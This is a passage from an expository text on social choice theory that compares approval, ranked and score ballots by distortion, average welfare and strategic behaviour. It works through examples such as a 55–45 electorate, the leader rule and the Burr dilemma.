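If 10 percent of voters approve the best candidate, the winner's total distance from voters can be nine times the best candidate's. This worst-case factor is 3 at 40 percent and 11 at 90 percent, so approvals are least informative when voters are very choosy or very generous. In every election, there is some distance that would keep the factor to 11/3 or less if all voters approved exactly the candidates within it, but voters would need to know more than the rankings to find it.

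Thresholds relative to a voter's favourite are easier to apply. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) let each voter approve the candidates whose distance from her is at most a chosen multiple of her distance from her favourite. With these approvals alone, distortion can grow in proportion to the number of voters, far worse than the 3 that rankings guarantee. But if the rule can also use the distances between candidates, taken for instance from their published positions, distortion falls to 1 + √2, about 2.41. Rankings with the same distances would still guarantee only 3.

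Polls can also provide information that limits distortion, which is unbounded if everyone is told to approve a fixed number of candidates. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, suggested publishing a poll of how many voters rank each candidate first. Each voter then goes down her ranking, approving candidates until those she has approved are together the favourites of at least 38.2 percent of voters. This guarantees a distortion of at most 2 + √5, or about 4.24, and no other way of using such polls in approval voting guarantees less. In the 55–45 example, both blocs would stop after their first choice, and A would win.

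The guarantee holds only if everyone follows the instructions, and even then it is worse than the guarantee of 3 that rankings allow. Whether approvals or rankings are better therefore depends on the model. Approvals at a common threshold are better when each voter's utilities add up to 1 and the rule must name a winner, while rankings are safer when voters and candidates have positions and nobody can tell voters where to put the threshold.

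### When rankings are nearly good enough

Distortion describes the worst set of utilities that fits the ballots, and real voters may never have such utilities. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* also studies the average case, assuming that voters' utilities are independent draws from the same known distribution, which treats all candidates alike. The best rule that uses only rankings then gives a candidate points for each ballot, equal to the average utility of a candidate ranked in that place. If utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices among three candidates have average utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These averages are evenly spaced, so the best rule is the Borda count. In the paper's tests with artificial data and one real data set, the Borda count and similar rules lost very little welfare on average.

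The 55–45 example shows why well-chosen points can work. The larger bloc places B 0.8 of the way from worst to best and the smaller bloc 0.6, for an average of 0.71. If officials knew this average and gave 1 point for first place, 0.71 for second and 0 for last, B would win with 71 points to 55 for A and 45 for C, exactly a tenth of the sincere score totals. The Borda count gives only half a point for second place on this scale, so it elects A. Officials would need a good estimate here of how much voters like their second choices, which they could get from a survey without changing the ballot.

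We can also measure how much each ballot loses on average. Suppose there are three candidates, a very large number of voters, and utilities that are independent, comparable between voters and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Call the difference between the best candidate and a random one the possible gain. The share of this gain that a rule delivers equals the correlation between a voter's points and her utilities, measured from the average on her own ballot. For the Borda count, the correlation is

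(1/2) / √(2 × 1/6) ≈ 0.866

where 1/2 is the average gap between a voter's best and worst candidates, and 2 and 1/6 are the average sums of squared deviations for the points and the utilities. The same calculation for other ballots gives:

| Ballot, if voters are sincere | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| First choice only | 75.0% |
| Ranking with Borda points | 86.6% |
| Approval of candidates above the voter's average | 87.5% |
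| Exact scores, normalized from 0 to 1 | 91.3% |

In 1978 the political economist Robert Weber compared approvals with the Borda count and found approvals slightly ahead with three candidates, as here. Scores do better than both, but they improve on a ranking by less than five percentage points. Going from a single name to a ranking gains more than twice as much. Normalization alone loses almost nine points, which no counting rule can recover.

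Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, proved more general results for large electorates. In his model, each voter's normalized utilities must be multiplied by an unknown number to make them comparable with other voters'. These numbers are independent across voters, with the same average and limited variance. Voters may also misjudge their own utilities, as long as their errors are independent and average zero. As the electorate grows, the probability that score voting elects the candidate with the highest welfare approaches 1, provided that the best candidate's lead in average utility doesn't shrink to zero. That condition is unnecessary if we accept a winner who is nearly the best. Halving the shortfall we accept quadruples the electorate size the theorem requires.

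For score voting, the normalized utilities can be almost anything. Approvals need stronger assumptions because, as Pivato points out, they only show whether a voter's utility for each candidate is high or low. One version of his theorem draws all utilities from a single distribution. In a huge electorate, every candidate then has almost the same average utility, so almost any winner is nearly the best, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. A more useful version allows any pattern of approvals, including blocs that vote alike. It assumes only that approved candidates' utilities come from one distribution and the other candidates' utilities from a distribution with a lower average. Pivato proved similar results for rankings scored with suitably chosen points. Pivato (2014) also gave conditions under which a large electorate's Condorcet winner has the highest welfare.

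All these theorems assume that strength of preference is unrelated to which side a voter is on. That isn't true in the 55–45 example, where rankings, approvals and normalized scores all fail to elect C even with a million voters in the same proportions. An election about a local airport might well be like this, with a few people living under the flight path and many others who would like slightly cheaper holidays.

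Flanigan and colleagues suggested changing how people rank the candidates, so that each voter judges a candidate by a weighted average of her own utility and the average utility of all voters. In the 55–45 example, the averages for everyone are 5.5 for A, 31.4 for B and 45 for C. If members of the larger bloc give the average a weight of 10 percent, they value A at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 9.55 and B at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 31.4 = 10.34. They now rank B first, and B wins by a majority. With a weight of 40 percent, they would rank C first. Flanigan and colleagues proved that if every voter has at least some minimum of this public spirit, Copeland's rule has a distortion that doesn't grow with the number of candidates, even with no restriction on utilities. Rankings can therefore reflect strength of preference across voters, but only if the voters themselves weigh their own utilities against other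 people's and have some idea of what others stand to gain or lose.

### Scores from badly calibrated judges

Scores can contain information that rankings lack, even when people use scales very differently, which is the usual reason given for discarding scores. Wang and Shah (2018) proved this for one kind of problem in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Two papers have true values x₁ and x₂, and two reviewers each receive one of them at random. Reviewer j gives a paper of value x the score fⱼ(x). The function fⱼ may be anything that rises with x, and an adversary may choose both functions to defeat whatever method is used to compare the scores. Since each reviewer sees only one paper, anyone relying on rankings alone can only guess which paper is better.

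Picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. Suppose one reviewer gives scores of 0.6 + 0.4x and the other gives 0.4x, so the first reviewer's paper always wins, whichever it is. Wang and Shah showed that no fixed rule for choosing from the scores beats guessing in every case. Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, y₁ and y₂:

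probability = (1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2

Here w can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as w(g) = g/(1 + g).

This works because gaps in the right direction are larger. Suppose the first paper is better. Depending on who reviews it, its lead in the scores is either f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) or f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂). The sum of these two numbers is

(f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)) + (f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂))

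which is positive because both reviewers' scores rise with the true value. At most one of the two leads can therefore be negative, and if one is, the other is larger in size. With true values of 0.9 and 0.4 and the two reviewers above, the better paper leads by 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.80 if the generous reviewer gets it and trails by 0.76 − 0.36 = 0.40 otherwise. The rule then picks the better paper about 54 percent of the time. This is a small improvement on guessing, but it needs no assumption about how the reviewers use the scale. Wang and Shah extended the method to more reviewers and more items, and to scores with random errors.

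Wang and Shah's proof assumes that each paper has one true value that both reviewers are trying to judge. The voters in the 55–45 example score A at 10 and 0 because they want different things, so correcting their scales would not make them agree. The reviewers' rankings are also uninformative because papers are assigned at random, whereas every voter can rank all the candidates. The reviewers may use strange scales, but they don't choose their scores to make a particular paper win, as voters might. Finally, the method improves the chance of putting items in the right order, but it doesn't measure how much better one item is than another, which adding up welfare requires.

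Some votes resemble peer review, such as a committee choosing the most capable applicant for a job. If its members agree on what makes an applicant capable, their scores can contain useful information that a ranking leaves out, even if one member's 7 means the same as another's 4. In a public election, one voter may give a candidate a 7 and another a 4 because they use the scale differently, disagree about the candidate's ability, or have different interests in the result.

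## Why a strategic voter uses only the top and bottom scores

A strategic voter cares only about who wins and scores the candidates to get the best result she can. Her ballot makes a difference only in a pivot event, a tie or near-tie between two candidates that one ballot can decide, so she should choose her scores as if one were about to happen. In a large electorate, this leads her to give every candidate either the highest or the lowest score, even if she has a moderate opinion of some of them.

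### The best ballot, step by step

Suppose she scores candidate i higher than candidate j by d points. Her ballot can turn a victory for j into one for i only if j would otherwise have led by no more than about d points. With a million voters, a lead of three points is about as likely as a lead of four, so the chance that her ballot matters is roughly proportional to d. We can write it as p(i,j) × d, where p(i,j) is the chance of a pivot event between i and j for each point of difference. If her ballot does matter, her utility changes by u(i) − u(j). Ties among three or more candidates are much rarer, so we can ignore them. Compared with abstaining, her expected gain from a ballot is then

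G = Σ p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)) × (s(i) − s(j))

where s(i) is her score for candidate i and the sum covers every pair of candidates. Robert Weber, who proposed approval voting in the 1970s, analysed ballots in this way in his own *Approval Voting* (1995). The next step is to collect everything that multiplies each candidate's score:

G = Σ s(i) × R(i)

R(i) = Σ p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)), summed over every other candidate j

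R(i) is what the voter gains from each extra point she gives candidate i. It doesn't depend on how many points she has already given i, so if the first point is worth giving, the tenth is too. She should give i a 10 if R(i) is positive and a 0 if it is negative. If R(i) is exactly zero, all scores for i are equally good, so she loses nothing by giving a 0 or a 10.

If i is the voter's favourite candidate, u(i) − u(j) is never negative, so R(i) can't be negative either, and no score for i is better than 10. By the same reasoning, no score is better than 0 for her least favourite. With three candidates, she only has to decide whether to give the middle one a 10 or a 0.

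### Better or worse than the expected contender

The rule becomes simpler if each candidate has a weight q(i), the weights add up to one, and p(i,j) is proportional to q(i) × q(j). The weights describe who is likely to be in contention if the race turns out to be close, which isn't quite the same as each candidate's chance of winning. Substituting them into the formula shows that R(i) is proportional to

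q(i) × (u(i) − ū), where ū = Σ q(j) × u(j)

She should therefore give a 10 to every candidate who is better than the weighted average ū and a 0 to every candidate who is worse. On an approval ballot, she should approve the candidates she would give a 10. If she knows nothing about the race, the weights are equal, and she approves everyone above the ordinary average. With three candidates, the assumption about weights holds for any positive pivot chances, but with four or more it can fail.

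A member of the smaller bloc in the 55–45 example has a utility of 0 for A, 60 for B and 100 for C. The table shows how she should vote when she expects the main contest to be between A and B, and when she expects it to be between B and C. The gains are on an arbitrary scale because the real chance that one vote decides the election is tiny.

| | Mainly A against B | Mainly B against C |
|---|---|---|
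| Weights for A, B and C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Weighted average utility | 34 | 74 |
| Value of each point for A | −17 | −7.4 |
| Value of each point for B | 10.4 | −5.6 |
| Value of each point for C | 6.6 | 13 |
| Gain from scores of 0, 0 and 10 | 66 | **130** |
| Gain from sincere scores of 0, 6 and 10 | 128.4 | 96.4 |
| Gain from scores of 0, 10 and 10 | **170** | 74 |

The voter's opinion of B is the same in both columns, but her optimal score for B changes from 10 to 0. In each case, the sincere ballot gives her about three quarters of the best possible gain.

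A voter who doesn't know which forecast to believe still does best by giving B a top or bottom score, because uncertainty about the race changes the pivot chances she should use but leaves the formula linear in her scores. If she considers the two forecasts equally likely, her average gain is 98 from a 0 for B, 112.4 from a 6 and 122 from a 10.

### Beliefs that the result confirms

Voters get much of their information about the race from polls, and may change their votes in response. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) looked for situations in which this process could stabilize. In a voting equilibrium, each voter casts a best ballot given the pivot chances, and the resulting totals are consistent with those chances. Specifically, if one candidate's expected total is higher than another's, the stronger candidate must be far more likely than the weaker one to tie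 with any third candidate. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one equilibrium always exists.

There may be several, as Weber illustrates with three candidates, whom we can call D, E and F:

- 30 percent of voters have utilities of 10 for D, 9 for E and 0 for F.
- 30 percent have 9 for D, 10 for E and 0 for F.
- 40 percent have 0 for both D and E, and 10 for F.

Suppose everyone expects D to lead under approval voting, with F second. The most likely tie is then between D and F, so everyone in the first two groups approves D. Whether they also approve E depends on how they compare it with D, because E is much more likely to tie with D, the expected leader, than with F. Those who prefer D approve only D, and those who prefer E approve both. D gets 60 percent, F 40 and E 30, which is the order everyone expected. If everyone had expected E to lead instead, the same reasoning would have made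 E the winner.

In a third equilibrium, a third of the voters in each of the first two groups approve both D and E, and everyone else approves only their favourite. Each candidate then expects approval from 40 percent of voters. This equilibrium requires a tie between D and E to be exactly nine times as likely as a tie between either of them and F. A voter who likes D best loses 1 unit of utility if her approval of E makes E beat D, but gains 9 if it makes E beat F. At those odds, approving E or not makes no difference to her expected utility, so voters with the same preferences can vote differently.

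This concept relies on the strong assumption that all voters share the same beliefs about the race and respond to them correctly. It also doesn't predict which equilibrium an electorate will reach. Weber notes that candidates have an incentive to influence voters' beliefs about who is viable, even if doing so doesn't change anyone's opinion of the candidates themselves.

### The leader rule

In some elections a voter needs very little information to find her best ballot. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, studied approval voting when everyone knows the expected totals but each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. Laslier notes that the name "Florida tremble" has been suggested for these errors, after the disputed count in the 2000 American presidential election.

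As the electorate grows, some ties become overwhelmingly likelier than others. For any candidate other than the expected winner, the likeliest tie by far is with the expected winner. For the expected winner, it is with the expected runner-up. The strategic voter can therefore judge each candidate by a single comparison:

- She approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner.
- She does not approve any candidate she likes less than the expected winner.
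- She approves the expected winner if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up.

Laslier's *The Leader Rule* (2009) gave this behaviour its name. The rule matches the weighted average above when almost all the weight is on the leader, a little is on the runner-up, and far less is on anyone else. The average is then almost equal to the leader's utility, but shifted slightly towards the runner-up's, so the leader is above the average for voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up and below it for those who prefer the runner-up.

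The rule gives the best response to any expected totals, whether or not they form an equilibrium, as long as there is a clear first and second place and the electorate is large enough. It uses only the voter's order of preference. A member of the smaller bloc approves B if A leads and leaves B out if C leads, whether B's utility to her is 1 percent or 99 percent of the way from A's to C's.

### Why a longer scale makes no difference

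If strategic voters never need the scores between 0 and 10, we might expect score voting to give the same results as approval voting. Núñez and Laslier's *Preference Intensity Representation* proves a version of this. A ballot is extreme if it separates at least two candidates and no mixture of other available ballots gives the same scores. The ballot with 0 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C is not extreme, because

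(0, 6, 10) = 0.6 × (0, 10, 10) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 10)

Two voting rules that add up points are strategically equivalent if every equilibrium under one has a counterpart under the other, with the same beliefs about pivot events and the same likely winners. Núñez and Laslier showed that two such rules are equivalent in Myerson and Weber's model whenever they have the same extreme ballots after rescaling the points.

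The proof starts with an equilibrium in which some voters cast a mixed ballot like the one above. Its expected gain is the weighted average of the gains from its parts, as in the table, where 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × 66 = 128.4. In equilibrium, the mixed ballot has the highest available gain. A weighted average can be that high only if every part has the same gain, so the parts are best ballots too. If 60 percent of these voters cast one part and 40 percent the other, each candidate's expected total stays the same. The pivot chances therefore stay the same, and no other voter has a reason to change. Repeating this step replaces all the mixed ballots with extreme ones. Dividing every score by 10 then turns the extreme score ballots into approval ballots without changing the order of the totals.

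Weber's third equilibrium illustrates the replacement. On a scale from 0 to 3, everyone who likes D best could give D a 3, E a 1 and F a 0, while E's supporters give E a 3, D a 1 and F a 0. The totals would be in the same proportions as when a third of these voters approve both D and E. Moderate scores can therefore appear in an equilibrium, but only when voters are indifferent to using them, and they don't make any new winner possible.

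The theorem also covers cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates. With two points, giving one each to D and E is halfway between giving both to D and giving both to E. The extreme ballots give all the points to one candidate, so cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality. Approval voting differs from plurality because it adds extreme ballots, such as one that fully supports two candidates. Adding more levels to approval voting's scale makes no strategic difference.

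Dhillon and Mertens, who defended the sum of normalized utilities as a social goal, expected voters to give only 0s and 1s for the same reason. But strategic equivalence doesn't guarantee that an electorate would elect the same candidate with a long scale as with a short one, because if there are several equilibria, voters might settle on a different one with each scale. The theorem also doesn't apply to voters who fill in their ballots sincerely.

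### A moderate score in a small electorate

The derivation assumes that each extra point is equally likely to be decisive. In a committee that isn't true, because one point may create a tie and the next may break it. Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters and scores of 0, 1 and 2. We can follow it through one voter, whose utilities are 0 for X, 6 for Y and 1 for Z.

Before the voter casts her ballot, X has 6 points and Z has 5. Y has 2, 3 or 4 points with equal probability, because another voter is choosing at random among three equally good ballots. A fair draw breaks any tie. She gives X a 0 and Y a 2, so Y will finish with 4, 5 or 6 points. She has yet to choose a score for Z.

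| Her score for Z | If Y finishes with 4 or 5 | If Y finishes with 6 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins (0) | X and Y tie (3) | 1.00 |
| 1 | X and Z tie (0.5) | All three tie (2.33) | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins (1) | Z wins (1) | 1.00 |

Her best score for Z is the middle one. It gives Z a chance against X when Y is too far behind, but doesn't let Z overtake the others when Y could win. Mixing the two extreme ballots would give her only 1.00, so the replacement argument fails. Each of the seven voters is casting a best ballot, and the equilibrium also holds when there is a small chance that voters make mistakes.

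The example shows that exaggeration isn't always optimal, but the example requires a voter to know other people's votes unusually precisely. An earlier version of the paper, *Overstating*, found that adding more grades doesn't greatly change the set of possible winners in small elections, even though voters there need not exaggerate. A middle score may sometimes help a committee member, but allowing such scores doesn't add many possible outcomes.

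### What remains of the voter's utilities

A strategic ballot from a large election can still depend on how strongly the voter feels. In the 55–45 example, a member of the smaller bloc gives B a 10 if

p(A,B) × 60 > p(B,C) × 40

The left side is her expected gain from helping B against A, and the right side is her expected loss from helping B against C. The condition holds if, when B is in a tie, the chance that C is the rival is less than 60 percent, the same figure we used to define her utility for B. In effect, she is choosing between B for certain and a lottery that elects C with the same chance that C is the rival, and A otherwise.

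However, her score for B shows only whether she prefers B to one particular lottery between A and C, and her beliefs about the race determine the odds in that lottery. In the first column of the table about her ballot, the lottery gives C a chance of one sixth, so her 10 shows that B's utility is more than one sixth of the way from A's to C's. In the second column the chance is five sixths, so her 0 shows that B's utility is less than five sixths of the way. Officials can't infer even this much unless they know her beliefs.

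Adding up many ballots could partly recover the lost information. If voters' estimates of the odds were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent within each bloc, 60 percent of the smaller bloc and 80 percent of the larger one would give B a 10. B's total would be 27 × 10 + 44 × 10 = 710, the same as with sincere scores. But voters who read the same polls will tend to have similar estimates, and then whole blocs will give B the same score. Under the leader rule, the odds are so extreme that only the order of a voter's utilities affects the ballot.

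So whether utilities matter depends on what makes the result uncertain. In Laslier's model, recording errors affect each candidate's total independently. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2019) instead assumes that the number of voters is random. If turnout among people who approve both A and B is unexpectedly high, A and B both gain, so their totals are correlated.

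Durand and colleagues studied three-candidate elections and looked for equilibria that survive small changes in the expected totals. They found that Myerson and Weber's conditions on the order of ties fail in every such equilibrium. In some of these equilibria, voters still need only their order of preference. In others, the relevant ties have comparable chances, and a voter approves her second choice only if its utility is above a cutoff. For every combination of preference orders, some utilities allow an equilibrium of the second kind. Strength of preference can therefore matter to strategic approval voters, even in a large electorate, but how it matters depends heavily on the model of turnout.

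Like normalized scores, strategic ballots don't show how much a voter has at stake overall. Weber points out that other arrangements could reveal this, such as making voting costly or giving each person a limited number of votes to use over a series of elections. Voters with only a slight preference might then abstain.

### Exaggeration and order reversal

As LeGrand notes, Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that under every reasonable voting rule, a voter can sometimes do better by casting a ballot that departs from their full order of preference. The ballot can depart from it through exaggeration or order reversal. Exaggeration makes some gaps between scores too large and others too small, and may give two candidates the same score even though the voter prefers one of them. Order reversal gives a candidate a higher score than one the voter prefers.

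With three candidates and a large electorate, a voter using score or approval voting can gain by exaggerating her preferences but never needs to reverse them, because she can always give her favourite the top score and her least favourite the bottom one. Other voting rules can require reversal. When our voter from the smaller bloc thinks the race is mainly between A and B, a point for B is worth 10.4 to her and a point for C, her favourite, only 6.6. In a plurality election she can support only one of them, so she should vote for B, but on a score ballot she gives both a 10.

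Under the Borda count, a voter can even do better by ranking the worst candidate above the middle one. Weber gives the example of a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 who thinks a close race is 70 percent likely to be between her first and second choices, 20 percent between her first and third, and 10 percent between her second and third. A point is then worth 5.5 to her if it goes to her first choice, −3 if it goes to her second, and −2.5 if it goes to her third. She would like to give the last two no points, but the Borda count requires her to give one of them a point, and giving it to her third choice does less harm. Under score voting, she can give both a 0. Núñez (2010), in *Sincere Scoring Rules*, proved that approval voting is the only scoring rule that leads strategic voters to vote sincerely with three candidates when turnout is random in the way Durand and colleagues assume.

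With four or more candidates, it can help a voter to score a less-preferred candidate above a more-preferred one. In Brams and Fishburn's example, the candidates form two pairs, and every other voter is indifferent between the two candidates in each pair. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* extends the point to score voting, with two liberals, L1 and L2, and two conservatives, C1 and C2. Rain will reduce turnout in either the liberal or the conservative part of the country, but nobody knows which, so a close race will probably be between the two liberals or between the two conservatives.

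Suppose this voter has utilities of 10 for L1, 8 for L2, 2 for C1 and 0 for C2. Let w be the pivot chance within each pair and v the chance for each liberal against each conservative. Then

R(L2) = w × (8 − 10) + v × (8 − 2) + v × (8 − 0) = 14v − 2w

R(C1) = w × (2 − 0) + v × (2 − 10) + v × (2 − 8) = 2w − 14v

If w is more than seven times v, she should give L1 and C1 the top score and L2 and C2 the bottom one, even though she much prefers L2 to C1. If w is less than seven times v, she should give both liberals the top score and both conservatives the bottom one. Strength of preference also matters here. The more she prefers the liberals, the smaller the chance of a contest between the parties needed to stop her from scoring C1 above L2.

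The rule based on a weighted average can't produce such a ballot. If each pivot chance is proportional to the product of the two candidates' weights, the product of the chances for L1–L2 and C1–C2 must equal the product of the chances for L1–C1 and L2–C2, which would make w equal to v. Reversal requires some candidates' totals to rise and fall together, and a single weight for each candidate can't represent that. The leader rule can't produce such a ballot either, because Laslier's recording errors are independent.

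*The strategic sincerity of Approval voting* (2014) gives two main reasons for skipping a candidate. One is that the totals are correlated. The other is that the voter expects the candidate to get no votes at all, though this reason disappears under certain conditions on how strongly voters feel. Skipping also depends on uncertainty. LeGrand observes that a voter who maximizes expected utility and knows every other ballot never needs to skip anyone.

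## How exaggeration changes who wins

A strategic voter in a large election gives every candidate either the top or the bottom score, but one such voter rarely changes the result. When many voters exaggerate, the winner depends on how many do so, which candidates they support, and how they expect others to vote.

### Exaggeration in the 55–45 example

When everyone scores sincerely from 0 to 10, B wins with 710 points to A's 550 and C's 450. Members of the larger bloc prefer A, and they can elect A by marking B down. Each one who gives B a 0 instead of an 8 takes 8 points from B's total, so 20 of them can create a tie and 21 can elect A, even if everyone else still votes sincerely. When A wins instead of B, each of the 55 voters in the larger bloc gains 2 units of utility and each of the other 45 loses 60. Welfare falls from 3,140 to 550.

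The smaller bloc can't elect C in the same way. Its members already give C a 10 and A a 0, so they can exaggerate only B's score. If 27 or more of them lower it from 6 to 0, the winner is A, the candidate they like least. They do better to raise B's score to 10. B still wins if the larger bloc is sincere, but 43 of its members, rather than 21, must then mark B down for A to win.

| Score for B from each of 55 | Score for B from each of 45 | A | B | C | Winner |
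|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (sincere) | 6 (sincere) | 550 | 710 | 450 | B |
| 0 | 6 (sincere) | 550 | 270 | 450 | A |
| 8 (sincere) | 0 | 550 | 440 | 450 | A |
| 8 (sincere) | 10 | 550 | 890 | 450 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 550 | 450 | 450 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 550 | 0 | 450 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 550 | 550 | 450 | A and B tie |
| 10 | 10 | 550 | 1,000 | 450 | B |

If all 55 members of the larger bloc give B a 0, B can't get more than 450 points, so a united majority can always elect A. These voters would give B a 10 only if they feared a win by C more than a win by B. B's campaign therefore has a reason to make C look strong, even though C can't win in any row of the table.

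Suppose both blocs follow the leader rule, under which a voter compares each candidate with the expected winner, and the expected winner with the runner-up. If polls show B ahead of A, the larger bloc gives a 10 only to A, and the smaller bloc gives a 10 to both B and C. A wins with 550 points to 450 for each rival. The next poll then shows A ahead, and nobody has a reason to change their vote. B and C are tied for second place, but both blocs vote the same way whichever is the runner-up. If the first poll shows C ahead of A, the two blocs' votes produce the tie between A and B in the table. Once a later poll shows A or B ahead, A wins again.

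Exaggeration here turns a method that responds to strength of preference into majority rule, so A, the larger bloc's favorite, wins however much anyone likes B. If B were worth 9.9 to the larger bloc and 99 to the smaller one, sincere scores would give B 990 of a possible 1,000 points, but the leader rule would still elect A with 550.

### Why strategic approval voting favours the Condorcet winner

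Laslier proved a general version of this result for approval voting. His proof assumes a large electorate in which nobody is indifferent between two candidates and everyone follows the leader rule. It also assumes that the election result confirms the forecast, with a clear winner x and a clear runner-up y.

Everyone who prefers x to y approves x and not y, and everyone else approves y and not x. Their approval shares therefore add up to 100 percent, and y, which has fewer approvals than x, has less than half. A voter approves any other candidate z exactly when she prefers z to x, so z's approval share is the share of voters who prefer z to x. That share is also below half, because z finished behind y. Against each rival, then, a majority prefers x, so x is the Condorcet winner.

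Laslier also showed that if a Condorcet winner exists and one rival comes closer than any other to beating that candidate, there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind. If there is no Condorcet winner, voters' responses to a forecast make it wrong. For any candidate the polls predict will win, there is another whom more than half of the voters prefer, and those voters will all approve that other candidate. Strategic approval voting therefore doesn't remove majority cycles.

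Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, studied three-candidate elections with random turnout instead of Laslier's recording errors. They proved that if there is a Condorcet winner and some voters hold each possible ranking, the Condorcet winner wins in at least one equilibrium under approval voting. Other equilibria might elect someone else, so they drew 10,000 random electorates and searched for every equilibrium in which voters use only their order of preference. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, 29.4 percent had an equilibrium of this kind, but only 0.1 percent had one that elected a different candidate.

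They also simulated a campaign that starts with a random poll. After each new poll, some voters switch to their best ballot given the polls so far. When a Condorcet winner existed, that candidate won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting, 66.1 percent under plurality, and 49.5 percent under a rule that makes everyone vote for exactly two of the three candidates. Plurality does badly because voters desert whoever comes third in the first poll, and that candidate never recovers. Because the first poll is random, that candidate is the Condorcet winner about a third of the time.

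Approval voting elects the Condorcet winner less often when voters ignore which candidates are likely to win. Durand and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Gehrlein and Lepelley in which a fixed, randomly chosen share of the electorate approves two candidates. In that analysis, plurality elects the Condorcet winner more often than approval voting does. When voters act strategically, approval voting elects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality, so strategy under approval voting can be an improvement for someone who believes in majority rule.

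### How the Condorcet winner can lose

The theorems rely on large electorates and particular kinds of uncertainty, and the Condorcet winner can lose without them. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006), in *Approval voting: three examples*, constructed an election with three voters in which nobody approves the Condorcet winner. The candidates, whom we can call P, Q, R and S, have these utilities:

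| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second voter | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Third voter | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

In a three-voter example from De Sinopoli and colleagues, S beats every other candidate head-to-head by two votes to one. They repeatedly removed any ballot if another would never give the voter a worse result and would sometimes give her a better one. After these removals, each voter approves only her favourite, so P, Q and R tie with one approval each and S gets none.

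All three voters prefer a fair draw among P, Q and R to a certain victory for S. The draw has an expected utility of 11/3, or about 3.67, for each voter, while S is worth only 3, so the expected total is 11 for the draw and 9 for S. S is nobody's favourite and is only slightly better than most voters' worst options. Someone who cares about strength of preference therefore shouldn't mind that S loses, even though it is the Condorcet winner.

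In another of their examples, the result under approval voting is harder to defend. One voter has utilities of 1,000, 867, 866 and 0 for four candidates, and in equilibrium she approves her first and third choices but skips the second. The other two voters choose at random between approving one candidate and approving two. The Condorcet winner, who also has the highest total utility, wins with probability 1/64, while the candidate who loses every one-on-one contest and has the lowest total utility wins with probability 31/64. Under plurality, the only result that passes the same strict test of stability is a certain win for the Condorcet winner.

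These elections have very few voters and four candidates, but neither feature seems essential. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2014), in *Counterexamples on the Superiority of Approval versus Plurality*, found a case with three candidates where plurality has a stable outcome that elects the Condorcet winner for certain, while approval voting has no stable outcome that gives that candidate any chance of winning.

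Núñez's *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* (2010) describes an exception. In a large electorate with random turnout, a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first can lose in equilibrium. Those voters all approve their favourite, so a rival can get more approvals only if some of them approve the rival too. They would do that to help block a third candidate they dislike, if they expected that candidate to be in the close race.

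Some patterns of opinion rule out such results. In *A study of Approval voting on Large Poisson Games*, Núñez showed that the Condorcet winner wins in equilibrium if preferences are single-peaked. This means that the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from her favourite in either direction. The 55–45 example is single-peaked, with B between A and C. The three-voter election isn't, because P and Q are each somebody's last choice and so would have to be at the two ends, with R and S between them. The first voter's ranking would then require S to be next to P, and the second voter's would require it to be next to Q, which can't both be true.

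### Two allies and a common opponent

Approval voting is supposed to let similar candidates run without dividing their supporters. In another group of 100 voters, 35 rank the candidates A, B, C and 25 rank them B, A, C. The other 40 want only C. The 60 voters who rank C last can easily defeat C if they approve both A and B. But A's supporters might make B beat A by approving B, and B's supporters face the same risk in approving A.

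| | B's supporters approve both | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters approve both** | A and B tie with 60 | B wins with 60 |
| **A's supporters approve only A** | A wins with 60 | C wins with 40 |

Each group does best if it approves only its own candidate while the other group approves both. If both groups approve only their own candidate, C wins. The political scientist Jack Nagel called this problem the Burr dilemma and compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

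The name refers to Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the American presidential election of 1800. Each member of the Electoral College then had two votes of equal weight, a system that *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting* (Nagel 2006) classes as a variant of approval voting. Nagel argues that the tie resulted "less from miscalculation than from a strategic tension" in the method. Smith and Smith, two advocates of score voting, accept his point but object to the example, because the two allies finished ahead of everybody else in 1800. They think the disaster would more plausibly have occurred in the Portuguese presidential election of 1986 if it had used approval voting.

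*"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system* explains that the danger is greatest when the allies look like the two front-runners, because each ally's supporters then see the other ally as the main threat. A poll that shows one ally well ahead of the other can solve the problem. If A leads and C is second, B's supporters approve A as well as B under the leader rule, and A wins with 60.

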